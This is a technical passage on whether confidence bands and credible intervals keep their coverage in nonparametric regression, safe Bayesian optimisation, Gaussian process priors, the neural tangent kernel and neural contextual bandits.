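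Hoffmann and Nickl study how to estimate probability densities. Genovese and Wasserman prove a similar result for regression in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, and the argument is easiest to follow when f may be any function. Suppose there are n inputs with one measurement each and normal noise of standard deviation σ, and that f is either flat or one of n functions that each have a spike at a different input. A few of the n noise values will be large anyway, so when the spike's location is unknown, data from a spiked function look almost the same as data from the flat one. A band with guaranteed coverage has to include the spike when it is real, so it must often be wide enough to include a spike even when f is flat.

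The largest spike that can hide in this way has height σ·√(ln(nη²)), and the average width of a band with coverage 1 − α is at least

(1 − 2α − 2η) · σ · √(ln(nη²))

for any η between 0 and ½ − α. With a million inputs, α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this is 2.1σ. It holds however smooth f really is, and it gets larger with n.

A limit L on the slope helps, because a spike of height h then needs a base wide enough to cover about 2nh/L measurements. The spike can stay hidden only if its height is at most of order (Lσ² ln n/n)^(1/3), which gives the rate for the rough class. Genovese and Wasserman conclude that the width of a band depends on the greatest roughness the user is willing to assume. They call the resulting widths "essentially arbitrary" because users hold such assumptions loosely and can hardly check them.

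The same applies to B. For a Matérn kernel, bounding the RKHS norm by B restricts the function to a Sobolev ball, a set of functions whose derivatives are limited in size. Genovese and Wasserman show that over such a ball a fixed-width band is optimal up to logarithmic factors, even for functions well inside the ball. Hoffmann and Nickl prove for a related class that the width must grow with a power of B, and that nobody can reliably estimate B from the data without further assumptions. The theorem's band is consistent with these results, since its width does not depend on the observed values y.

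### Excluding the functions that cause the trouble

Narrower bands are possible if we assume that f has no hidden spikes. Hoffmann and Nickl remove from the rough class every function that is not smooth but lies within a distance ρ of a smooth one. If B is known, a band can keep its coverage over the remaining functions and narrow for the smooth ones exactly when ρ is at least of order (ln n/n)^(1/3), the width for the rough class. To build this band, they test whether the data are compatible with a smooth function, then use the narrow band if so and the wide band otherwise. The removed functions are the ones this test could misclassify as smooth.

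An earlier condition, from Giné and Nickl in 2010, belongs to a family known as self-similarity conditions. Let Kₗf be a version of f without any detail finer than about 2^(−l), and let a be the smoothness of f (1 for a limited slope, 2 for a limited second derivative). The condition is that, for all large enough l,

c·2^(−la) ≤ max |f − Kₗf| ≤ B·2^(−la).

Every function in the class satisfies the right-hand inequality. The left-hand one requires f to have a minimum amount of detail at every fine scale, which rules out functions that look smooth at the scales the data can resolve but are rough at finer ones. A statistician can then estimate the smoothness from the coarser scales and assume that it is the same at the finer ones.

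The excluded functions are rare in a mathematical sense. Hoffmann and Nickl build random functions from wavelets, which are small waves of many sizes and positions. The probability that such a function has less than a tenth of the permitted detail at scales finer than 2^(−5) is at most 10⁻³².

That figure is reassuring only if the functions met in practice come from a similar distribution. Smooth functions with one narrow spike are quite ordinary, for instance the response of a machine that shakes badly at one particular speed. No dataset can rule out a spike narrow enough to fit between its data points, so users have to assume the condition holds.

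Low and Ma (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets"*, simulated a function of this kind, which is flat except for a triangular peak on a tenth of the interval. They tried a band that narrows for smooth functions and is designed to cover f at most points, but not necessarily all. With 1,024 measurements, it contained the whole function in 91.2% of 500 simulated datasets. With 8,192 measurements, it was a third as wide and contained the whole function in only 29.8%. It usually missed no more than 2.4% of the interval, presumably around the peak. That might be acceptable for plotting the function, but an optimiser looking for the maximum needs the band to be right around the peak.

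Genovese and Wasserman weaken the guarantee in another way. If f is close to a simple function apart from isolated spikes, their band only has to cover the simple function. Hoffmann and Nickl also describe a band that narrows for smooth functions and eventually covers every fixed function in the rough class. They call it "dishonest" because the number of observations needed for coverage depends on the unknown function.

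### A limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose dropping B from the safety argument. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe input to try next, but it extends the safe set by a simpler rule. After a measurement y at x, it adds every input x' with

y − E − L·|x − x'| ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible noise value. The proof takes one line: f(x) is at least y − E, and between x and x' the function can fall by at most L·|x − x'|. If h = 0, y = 1, E = 0.1 and L = 2, every input within 0.45 of x is safe. The guarantee holds with certainty, and neither a wrong kernel nor a wrong multiplier can affect it.

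In the same simulations as before, LoSBO made no unsafe choices, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%. It did better than SafeOpt run with the true norm, but there is no proof that it will explore properly.

The new assumption is that someone knows both L (a Lipschitz constant) and E. Fiedler argues that an engineer can judge a limit on the slope, because it describes how sensitive a machine is to its settings. This is an advantage over the norm. But L can't be determined from the measurements either, because the steepest slope between data points is only a lower limit, and the function could have a narrow, steeper bump between two of them. In the simulations, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%. LoSBO also needs noise with a hard limit, which normally distributed noise does not have.

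A slope limit is also a weak assumption for building a band over the whole domain. In one dimension, the band's width shrinks as (ln n/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of measurements, so halving the width takes about 8 times as many measurements. In d dimensions it takes about 2^(d+2) times as many, or about four million times as many when d = 20.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep B and try to estimate it. Wenzel and colleagues measure f on finer and finer grids, compute the smallest norm of any function that fits the data each time, and extrapolate the squared norms to zero grid spacing. For Matérn and similar kernels, they prove that the remaining error shrinks like a power of the grid spacing if f is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires. The new assumptions are this extra smoothness, noiseless measurements, and the freedom to measure anywhere safely. The grids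 must also be fine enough for the squared norms to follow the extrapolated trend, and the method would miss a bump narrower than the finest grid spacing.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) uses noisy data from a running experiment. A small neural network first predicts the norm of f from the norm of the posterior mean and the density of the measurements. The algorithm then generates many random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise. Each function is a weighted sum of bumps, and the weights and positions not used to match the measurements are drawn at random. B must exceed the average norm of these functions by a margin that accounts for the limited number of functions. For a function of norm 1, the required B was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

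The new assumption is that the norm of f is at most the expected norm of the random functions. That expected norm depends on how many bumps the user includes and how large the weights may be, so the user still has to guess how complex f is, in a different form. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate the assumption, especially those with a very large norm and few measurements.

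Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use a ranking instead of the average. They generate 1,000 random functions, discard those with the largest norms (their settings allow nearly 80), and set B to at least the largest remaining norm. The new assumption is that, given the data, the norm of f is an independent draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If so, they can be 99% confident that B is large enough with probability at least 90%.

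In a test on 200 functions, B was too small only twice. But the test functions were random sums of bumps, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of functions. The algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

Tokmak and colleagues concede that this assumption puts a prior on f, which "essentially" places them in the Bayesian setting. The 90% is then a probability over functions that resemble the random ones, and it may be wrong for a particular machine.

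## What a well-specified prior means

A Gaussian process prior replaces the bound B on the norm of f with a probability distribution over functions. Nobody has to supply B, but credible intervals have their stated coverage only on average over functions drawn from the prior.

### Coverage averaged over functions

A prior is well specified if the true function is a typical draw from it and the noise level and hyperparameters (settings such as the kernel's length-scale) are correct. The exact assumption is that f and the noise follow the model of Gaussian process regression, with the same k and σ² that the user enters into the formulas. Given the data, f(x) is then normal with mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x), so

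P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ 1.96·s(x) | data ) = 0.95.

This holds for every dataset, so it also holds at an input that an optimiser picks based on the data. Under a well-specified prior, the selection effects described earlier do not reduce the interval's coverage at the selected input. However, the 95% is still the coverage rate over repetitions that each draw a new function and new noise.

Any particular function has probability zero under most Gaussian process priors, so a "typical" f has to mean one that shares the properties of nearly all draws, such as their size and roughness. A user can check some of these properties by computing yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, which has mean n and standard deviation √(2n) if the prior is well specified. For the measurement y = 5 in the earlier example, it is 24.8 instead of about 1. A value near n supports the prior much less than a value far from n counts against it, because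 the number depends on f only at the measured inputs.

### Draws from a Gaussian process lie outside its RKHS

It would be natural to expect a draw from a Gaussian process to lie in the RKHS of the same kernel. For most common kernels it almost never does. Under mild conditions, every function in the RKHS has the form

f = Σ aᵢ √λᵢ φᵢ, with ‖f‖² = Σ aᵢ²,

where the φᵢ are fixed patterns, often waves of increasing frequency, and the λᵢ are positive numbers that shrink towards zero. A draw from the Gaussian process has the same form, but its aᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Each aᵢ² averages 1, so the sum grows without limit and the draw has no finite norm.

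Driscoll's zero-one law (1973) determines whether draws from a Gaussian process lie in the RKHS of a second kernel. If the process's kernel and the second kernel have the same eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues λᵢ and γᵢ respectively, a draw lies in the second kernel's RKHS with probability one if Σ λᵢ/γᵢ is finite, and with probability zero otherwise. If the two kernels are the same, every term is 1 and the sum is infinite, so a draw lies in the RKHS of its own kernel with probability zero. *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026) extends the law to a wider class of function spaces.

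How far the draws lie outside the RKHS depends on the kernel and the number of input dimensions d. Kanagawa and colleagues show that draws from a Matérn process have d/2 fewer derivatives than functions in its RKHS. With ν = 5/2, the draws have just under 2.5 derivatives in any dimension, while functions in the RKHS must have 3 in one dimension and 12.5 in twenty. Draws from a squared-exponential process are infinitely differentiable and lie only just outside their RKHS.

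For these kernels, the prior and the norm limit are therefore incompatible assumptions. If f is drawn from the prior, no B is large enough for the theorem to apply. If f has a finite norm, it belongs to a set with prior probability zero, so a guarantee that averages over draws does not cover it. This was true of the functions of norm 10 on which a multiplier of 2 failed in about a quarter of the datasets.

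The choice between the two assumptions matters less for the estimate than for its error bar. Kanagawa and colleagues note that when the penalty matches the noise level, the mean μ converges at the best possible rate even for functions as rough as draws from the prior. But that rate doesn't imply that an interval around μ has the right width.

A kernel built from a finite number m of features is an exception, because its draws do lie in the RKHS. The squared norm of a draw averages m, so with a million features the norm is about 1,000. The theorem would then apply, but the norm bound B alone would add about 1,000 to the multiplier.

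### Coverage for one draw from the prior

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, credible sets are also approximate confidence sets in a model with a few parameters and plenty of data. This is the usual justification for treating credible sets as confidence sets. *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression* (Cox, 1993) shows that the result fails when the unknown is a whole function. For almost every function drawn from the paper's Gaussian prior, the coverage of a 95% credible region falls below any positive level at infinitely many sample sizes.

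Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, reproduced the failure in a very simple model. It replaces the function with an infinite list of coefficients θ₁, θ₂, …, one for each wave, and measures each of them with independent noise:

Xᵢ = θᵢ + Zᵢ/√n, with Zᵢ standard normal.

In his main example, the prior makes θᵢ normal with mean zero and variance 1/i². The credible set is a ball containing every list within distance r of the posterior mean. For functions, this distance is the root-mean-square difference over all inputs, so a ball is less demanding than a band.

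The posterior mean is biased because it shrinks every measurement towards zero. The posterior spread already accounts for the average of this bias over draws from the prior, but the bias for a fixed function may be larger or smaller. Freedman expresses the difference from the average as a number U that depends on the function and on n. U is roughly standard normal across draws, but for a single function it fluctuates as n grows, eventually taking arbitrarily large positive and negative values.

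By his formulas, the coverage of a 95% ball for large n is about 96% when U = 0, 84% when U = 2 and 50% when U = 4.65. At a given sample size, about one draw in 44 has U above 2, and one in 600,000 has U above 4.65. Hardly any functions have very poor coverage at the sample size in use, although almost every function has it at some sample size.

A slightly larger ball also removes most of the problem. At n = 10,000, the radius of the 95% ball is only 7% larger than the typical error, so small changes in the bias matter. If the radius were 10% larger, coverage would fall below 50% only for U above 13. Cox's result is therefore a weak objection to credible sets under a well-specified prior, and a wrong prior is a much bigger problem.

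### A prior smoother than the truth

Suppose that the true coefficients are θᵢ = 1/i, the pattern of a sawtooth wave with its sudden jumps. The prior variance 1/i² fits them well. A user who expects a smoother function might choose 1/i⁴ instead, and the posterior for θᵢ is then normal with

mean n·Xᵢ/(n + i⁴) and variance 1/(n + i⁴).

When n = 10,000, the 20th coefficient, whose true value is 0.05, is measured with a standard error of 0.01, so the data show fairly clearly that it isn't zero. But the prior standard deviation is only 0.0025. The posterior mean is therefore about 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.0024, which leaves the true value about 19 standard deviations away. The prior has pulled the estimate away from the true value and made the interval around it about a quarter as wide as the measurement alone would give.

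The same thing happens to most coefficients beyond the tenth, and the errors add up:

| Prior variance of θᵢ | n | Radius of 95% ball | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i² | 10,000 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| 1/i⁴ | 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.29 |
| 1/i² | 100,000,000 | 0.0126 | 0.0125 |
| 1/i⁴ | 100,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.091 |

With the smoother prior, the error is about 7 times the ball's radius at first and about 80 times after a ten-thousandfold increase in data. The error shrinks, but the radius shrinks much faster.

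Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors*, prove that coverage tends to zero for some functions if the prior is smoother than the truth, and tends to one if the prior is rougher, with the credible set's radius still of the right order. They conclude that Cox's result holds only for priors that are too smooth. Cox's setting fits this, because draws from a prior of smoothness α fall just short of having α derivatives.

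An optimiser needs the value of f at a single input, and the prior has to be rougher by a further half a derivative for credible intervals to cover that value. Averages of f over a region are easier to cover, and their credible intervals can have exactly the stated coverage when the prior isn't too smooth. *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors* (Baek and Papagiannouli, 2024) proves that intervals for such quantities are conservative under suitable smoothness conditions in models where f enters through a differential equation, such as one describing the flow of water through rock.

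### Letting the data choose the smoothness

A deliberately rough prior gives safe but wide intervals, and the user has to know how smooth f is to be sure the prior is rough enough. In practice, most people estimate the smoothness from the same data. No band can adapt to unknown smoothness and keep its coverage for every function, so intervals built this way must lose coverage for some functions.

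Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets*, identify functions for which credible balls have good coverage and functions for which they don't. They give θᵢ the prior variance i^(−1−2α) and choose the α under which the observed data are most probable. Their counterexample has coefficients that shrink steadily, apart from long runs of zeros. At a given noise level, the data reveal only the coefficients up to some index. When that index falls at the end of a run of zeros, the chosen α corresponds to a function much smoother than the real one, which makes the credible ball too small. Coverage tends to zero along a sequence of such noise levels.

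The method works for functions with a "polished tail", meaning that for some constants L₀, N₀ and ρ,

Σ_{i ≥ N} θᵢ² ≤ L₀ · Σ_{N ≤ i ≤ ρN} θᵢ² for every N ≥ N₀.

In words, the coefficients beyond any point must not add up to much more than those in the block just after it. This is weaker than the self-similarity conditions described earlier. For functions that meet this condition, coverage tends to one once the user multiplies the radius by a large enough constant, though the constant in the proof grows exponentially with the greatest smoothness the method may choose.

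Almost every draw from one of these priors has a polished tail, so anyone who accepts the prior should accept the polished tail condition. But the data can't confirm the condition, because it concerns coefficients hidden by the noise.

*Adaptive Bayesian credible sets in regression with a Gaussian process prior* (Sniekers and van der Vaart, 2015) estimates the scale of the prior from the data and proves a similar theorem for ordinary regression when the function has a polished tail. Under further conditions, suitably widened intervals cover f at any chosen fraction of the measured inputs below 100%. This is again coverage on average over inputs. *Asymptotic Frequentist Coverage Properties of Bayesian Credible Sets for Sieve Priors* (Rousseau and Szabo, 2016) proves comparable results for classification and for estimating probability densities.

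### Fitted scales and length-scales

The standard way to fit a kernel's hyperparameters is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed data after averaging over all functions in the prior. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(K + σ²I).

The first term is low when the data are too large or too rough for the prior, and the second is low when the prior is spread over many possible datasets. The fitted values then go into μ(x) and s(x) as if they had been known in advance.

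Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, analyse the simplest case, in which the measurements have no noise and the user fits only an overall scale. The fitted scale is

√( yᵀK⁻¹y / n ),

and it multiplies s(x). The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared norm of the smallest function that matches the data, so it can't exceed ‖f‖². The fitted standard deviation is therefore at most ‖f‖·s(x)/√n, while the worst-case error without noise is ‖f‖·s(x). With 100 measurements, the fitted error bar is at most a tenth of the worst-case one.

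Karvonen and colleagues prove that when the scale is fitted to the data, overconfidence for Matérn and similar kernels can't grow faster than about √n, even if f is much rougher than the prior assumes. They call this "slow" overconfidence, but with 10,000 measurements the factor can reach about 100. Overconfidence can be far worse with a fixed scale. Fitting the scale therefore gives partial protection against a wrong prior, but the proof doesn't cover the other hyperparameters.

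Fitting the length-scale of a squared-exponential kernel can be worse. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study a close approximation to this kernel in the coefficient model. With the length-scale fitted by marginal likelihood, coverage tends to zero for every self-similar function of finite smoothness, the well-behaved functions that the method of Szabó and colleagues covers. The fitted ball shrinks faster than any method can estimate such functions, so multiplying its radius by a constant doesn't help. Multiplying by a constant times ln n does, as does a logarithmic correction to the fitted length-scale. For extremely smooth (analytic) functions, a constant factor is enough.

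The theorem concerns the limit of large n, but Hadji and Szábo found the same behaviour in simulations of regression and classification with small samples. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) reports that the calibration of Gaussian process intervals depends strongly on how the user selects the hyperparameters, and proposes recalibrating the intervals afterwards.

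### From weights to functions

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over the weights, usually independent normal distributions with mean zero. Each set of weights defines a function, so a prior over weights also gives a prior over functions.

Radford Neal worked out in the 1990s what this prior looks like for a very wide network. Consider a network with one hidden layer of H units,

f(x) = (1/√H) Σ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

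where φ is a fixed bounded function and each unit has its own random weights vⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ. The output is a sum of H independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly normal as H grows, so the network becomes a Gaussian process with kernel

k(x, x') = E[v²] · E[ φ(w·x + b) φ(w·x' + b) ].

Neal's proof gave no formula for the kernel, but Christopher Williams supplied one for several choices of φ in 1997 (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022, *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*).

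The prior over functions therefore follows from the architecture, the function φ and the variances of the weights. Engineers choose these because they make training work well, not because the function that maps photographs to correct labels looks like a random draw from the resulting prior. We know that function only from its values on labelled examples. A test like the one based on yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y can expose a bad prior, but it can't confirm properties such as a polished tail, which depend on detail that the examples don't reveal.

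The choice of prior may still matter with more data. Freedman warns that his conclusions also apply to models with a large but finite number of parameters, because the data overwhelm the prior only when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. Many networks have more weights than training examples.

Even with a good prior, we would still have to compute the posterior. A common shortcut is to treat the weights as independent in the posterior. Juengermann and colleagues describe a proof by Coker and colleagues that, for one choice of φ, the mean prediction under this shortcut tends to zero as the network gets wider, whatever the data.

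### Cold posteriors

In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported evidence that standard Bayesian neural networks are misspecified in practice. They raised the posterior density to the power 1/T. Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, while a smaller T gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated on the weights with the highest density. An image classifier and a film-review classifier both made clearly better predictions with T well below 1 than with T = 1.

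If the prior and the noise model were right and the computation was accurate, T = 1 would give the best expected log score, averaged over draws from the prior. So at least one of the three was probably wrong. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior, because a network with weights drawn from that prior tended to put nearly all images in the same few classes.

Later researchers proposed other causes. Laurence Aitchison pointed out that benchmark datasets are often curated to keep only images whose labels several people agree on, which makes the labels less noisy than the model assumes. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues computed posteriors far more accurately and found that the effect largely disappeared without data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image and makes it unclear how many independent observations there are. Also in 2021, Lorenzo Noci and colleagues showed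 that artificial curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone.

A cold posterior is therefore a sign of misspecification, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Tuning the temperature T can improve predictions on familiar data, but it doesn't make the prior well specified or guarantee coverage for a fixed function.

### Pretrained networks as priors

A network trained on a large general dataset has learned features useful for many tasks, so functions close to it are more plausible than functions with random weights. In 2022, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used this idea to build a prior for new tasks. They fitted a normal distribution to the weights found during pretraining and widened it to allow for differences between tasks. This prior gave better predictions than standard priors centred on zero.

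TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2025, is a neural network that makes predictions for small tables of data. Its developers wrote a program that generates artificial datasets and trained the network on millions of them to predict missing entries. Given a new table, the network approximates the Bayesian prediction under the prior that program defines. The prior is explicit, so researchers can draw datasets from it and compare them with real tables.

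Pretraining makes the averaging argument more realistic. If a new task is like a random draw from the tasks the prior is based on, and the computation is accurate, credible intervals have the right coverage on average over tasks. But if a particular task is unusual, a prior concentrated too tightly around the pretrained weights would cause the same error as the smooth prior in the sawtooth example. The intervals may also be too narrow if the pretraining data included the new task's labels, because the calculation would count the same evidence twice.

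## Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

Neal showed that a very wide network with random weights is a draw from a Gaussian process, but engineers rarely compute the posterior of that process. Instead, they train the network by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For extremely wide networks, this training is also kernel regression, with a kernel called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If practical networks behaved enough like extremely wide ones, the theorem's confidence band could apply to them.

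### From gradients to a kernel

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights, θ₀ their random starting values and f(x; θ) the output at x. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output at θ₀, which has one entry for each weight and gives the rate at which the output changes with that weight. As long as the weights stay close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights. It is therefore a linear regression whose features are the entries of g(x). Inner products of features always define a kernel, and here that kernel is the NTK:

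k(x, z) = g(x)·g(z).

Two inputs are similar if the weight changes that raise the output at one of them also raise it at the other.

Now suppose we train the linearised network on the squared loss ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² in very small steps, with learning rate η. The weights move at the rate −η Σ g(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ). Taking the inner product with g(x) gives the rate at which the output changes at any input:

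df(x)/dt = −η Σ k(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The weights have dropped out of the equation, leaving only the kernel and the training errors. Because the equation is linear, we can solve it exactly. The training errors split into components, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix K, and a component with eigenvalue a shrinks like exp(−ηat). By the time a component with eigenvalue 1 has fallen to 1% of its original size, one with eigenvalue 0.01 is still at 95%. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), which introduced the kernel, presents this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow components, which may be mostly noise.

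If training continues until the errors vanish, the output at x is

f₀(x) + kₓᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀),

where f₀(x) is the output before training and the column f₀ holds its values at the training inputs. A network that starts with an output of zero everywhere therefore ends at the posterior mean μ(x) of GP regression with σ² = 0.

The theorem needs a positive λ, though. *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek, 2024) obtains one by adding a penalty c‖θ − θ₀‖² to the average squared error. After training, a sufficiently wide network then predicts the posterior mean for a noise variance of n·c. The paper also removes the effect of random initialization by adding f₀ to the labels before training and subtracting it from the predictions afterwards.

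### Why the kernel stays fixed

So far g(x) has been constant, but in a real network the gradients change as the weights move. Neal's one-hidden-layer network shows why this matters less when the number of units m is large. With a single number as input and without the weights bⱼ, it is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ vⱼφ(wⱼx),

with standard normal starting weights. Differentiating with respect to every vⱼ and wⱼ gives

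k(x, z) = (1/m) Σ [ φ(wⱼx)φ(wⱼz) + vⱼ²·φ′(wⱼx)φ′(wⱼz)·xz ].

This is an average over m independent random units, so it approaches a fixed value as m grows, with fluctuations of order 1/√m. The first term alone would lead to Neal's kernel, and the second comes from training the hidden layer.

Training hardly changes this average. The output's derivative with respect to each weight is of order 1/√m, so the m units can together change the output by a fixed amount even if each weight moves by only about 1/√m. Each term in the average then changes by about 1/√m, so the kernel changes by no more than that. Jacot and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks of any depth, the NTK in the infinite-width limit does not depend on the random weights and stays constant during training. This limit is called the kernel regime.

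Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved how quickly networks approach it. At a given input, the gap between the network's output and that of its linearised version stays below a constant times 1/√m throughout training. Halving the guaranteed gap thus takes four times the width. The proof assumes the following:

- The network uses the NTK parametrisation, which puts factors like the 1/√m above inside the function. (The result also holds for the standard parametrisation if the learning rate shrinks suitably with width.)
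- Training uses squared loss and computes each step from the whole dataset.
- The learning rate is below 2 divided by the sum of the kernel matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues.
- The smallest eigenvalue is positive, and the dataset stays the same while the width grows.

The constant in front of 1/√m can be enormous. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, note that it depends on the number of layers L and the number of training examples. Published proofs require the width to grow polynomially with the number of examples, and either as L⁶ or exponentially with L.

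Proofs of this kind are often pessimistic, and Lee and colleagues found much better agreement in experiments. A network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, trained on 256 images, stayed close to its linearised version. So did a modified WideResNet, a type of image-recognition network, with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. But they deliberately kept the learning rates small, and the gap grew with the size of the dataset. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the outputs can keep growing indefinitely, and the network and its linearised version could drift far apart late in training.

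### What the kernel regime would provide

In the kernel regime, a network trained with the distance penalty computes the posterior mean μ(x), its gradients determine s(x), and the theorem gives the multiplier β. Billions of weights would not by themselves make the band wide, because the log-determinant comes from a matrix with one row per observation.

The theorem's first premise would hold, because the limiting NTK depends only on the architecture and the scale of the random weights, which an engineer can fix before seeing any labels. But the theorem would still require a bound B on the norm of f. For a linearised network, this norm is the shortest distance the weights must move from θ₀ for the change in output to equal f. Nobody knows this distance for the function that maps photographs to correct labels, so even an infinitely wide network would have a guarantee only if someone could supply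 B.

The formula for s(x) is still useful as a source of uncertainty scores. When there is no noise, it subtracts kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ from the prior variance. This term is what kernel regression would predict at x if each training input's label were its similarity to x. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (*Contextual Similarity Distillation*, 2025) train a single network to make this prediction for any x, which avoids inverting the huge matrix K. Their score was about as good as the disagreement within a deep ensemble, and sometimes better, at detecting images from unfamiliar datasets and at guiding exploration in a video game. However, the method relies on several approximations and has no proof of coverage for the networks they used.

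### Neural bandits

Bandit algorithms are the most direct attempt to use the theorem's band with a neural network. In a contextual bandit problem, an agent chooses among K actions in each of T rounds. A list of d numbers describes each action, and the agent sees a noisy reward only for the action it takes. Choosing which advertisement to show each visitor to a website is an example. If h(x) is the unknown expected reward of an action x, the regret is the total expected reward lost by not always taking the best action:

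R = Σ [ h(best action in round t) − h(action taken in round t) ].

With expected rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T. An algorithm learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average regret per round then goes to zero.

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, introduced NeuralUCB, which follows the same principle as GP-UCB. It trains a network on the rewards seen so far and takes the action with the highest value of f(x) + β·s(x), where s(x) comes from the network's current gradients. In the notation of the theorem, their multiplier is

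β = c₁·[ S + (R/√λ)·√( ln det(I + K/λ) + c₂ + 2 ln(1/δ) ) ] + c₃,

where R is again the scale of the noise. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = c₃ = 0, this is exactly the theorem's multiplier with S in place of B. The three corrections allow for the difference between the network and kernel regression, and c₃ also allows for unfinished training.

The regret guarantee follows from the band. If the band contains h, the best action's expected reward is at most its upper edge, which is at most the upper edge of the action taken. The loss in that round is therefore at most the width of the band at the chosen action, 2β·s(x). Adding up these widths and writing Λ for the log-determinant over all TK actions on offer, Zhou and colleagues obtain a regret of at most order

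√(TΛ) · (S + √Λ).

They say the result assumes only that h is bounded, but it also requires a norm bound through S, which must be at least √2 times the smallest norm of any function in the NTK's RKHS that agrees with h at all TK actions. This smallest norm is finite for every h if the kernel matrix is invertible, but it can grow with T unless h has a bounded RKHS norm.

The proof also requires a width of at least order T⁷L²¹, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a two-layer network and 10,000 rounds, T⁷L²¹ is about 2 × 10³⁴. Zhou and colleagues note that this requirement is probably far larger than necessary. Their experiments with that depth and number of rounds used a width of 20 and replaced the formula for the multiplier with a constant chosen by trial. NeuralUCB had much lower regret than algorithms based on linear models or a standard kernel. It also beat a version that kept the gradients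 fixed at θ₀, although that version matches the kernel theory more closely. NeuralUCB's practical advantage therefore seems to come partly from changes in the features, but the theory requires those changes to be negligible.

The regret bound can also be vacuous, even at infinite width. If Λ grows faster than √T, the bound exceeds T. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2021) bounds the growth of the NTK's information gain by about T^((d−1)/d), which is faster than √T for any d above 2. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) also discusses this weakness of the earlier bounds.

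Kassraie and Krause assume that h has an NTK norm of at most B and that the width is polynomial in T. They prove that a variant of the algorithm, which arranges the data so that a smaller multiplier is enough, has regret of order T^((2d−1)/(2d)), again apart from logarithmic factors. This grows only slightly more slowly than T. With d = 20, the guaranteed average loss per round shrinks like T^(−1/40), so halving it takes about a trillion times as many rounds.

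### Tests at practical widths

Wenger and colleagues tested whether networks are close enough to the kernel regime for such results to be useful. One test used a condition from Guodong Zhang and colleagues, who had proved that a certain fast training method works when the network is nearly linear in its weights. Let J(θ) be the matrix whose rows are the gradients at the training inputs, and let a be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at the start. The condition is that

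‖J(θ) − J(θ₀)‖ ≤ √a/6

for all weights θ within a distance of 3‖y − f₀‖/√a from θ₀. In a perfectly linear network the left-hand side is zero.

The easiest case was a two-layer network with two inputs and 16 training examples, where only the first layer was trainable. Theory guarantees that the condition holds for this problem if the network is wide enough. Wenger and colleagues drew random weights at the maximum distance and measured how much the gradients changed. The condition failed at every width they tried, up to 10 million. In theory, the change shrinks only as m^(−1/6), where m is the width, so halving the change requires a network 64 times as wide. The condition also clearly failed for networks with three and five layers. A WideResNet with 400 training images exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude, and exceeded it by even more with more images.

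This condition is sufficient but not necessary for the fast training method, and it covers all weights within the given distance, including many that gradient descent would never visit. A network could fail the test and still give nearly the same predictions as its linearised version, as some did in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. Failing the test at a width of 10 million means that this proof doesn't apply there, which matters a great deal for a guarantee but less for an approximation.

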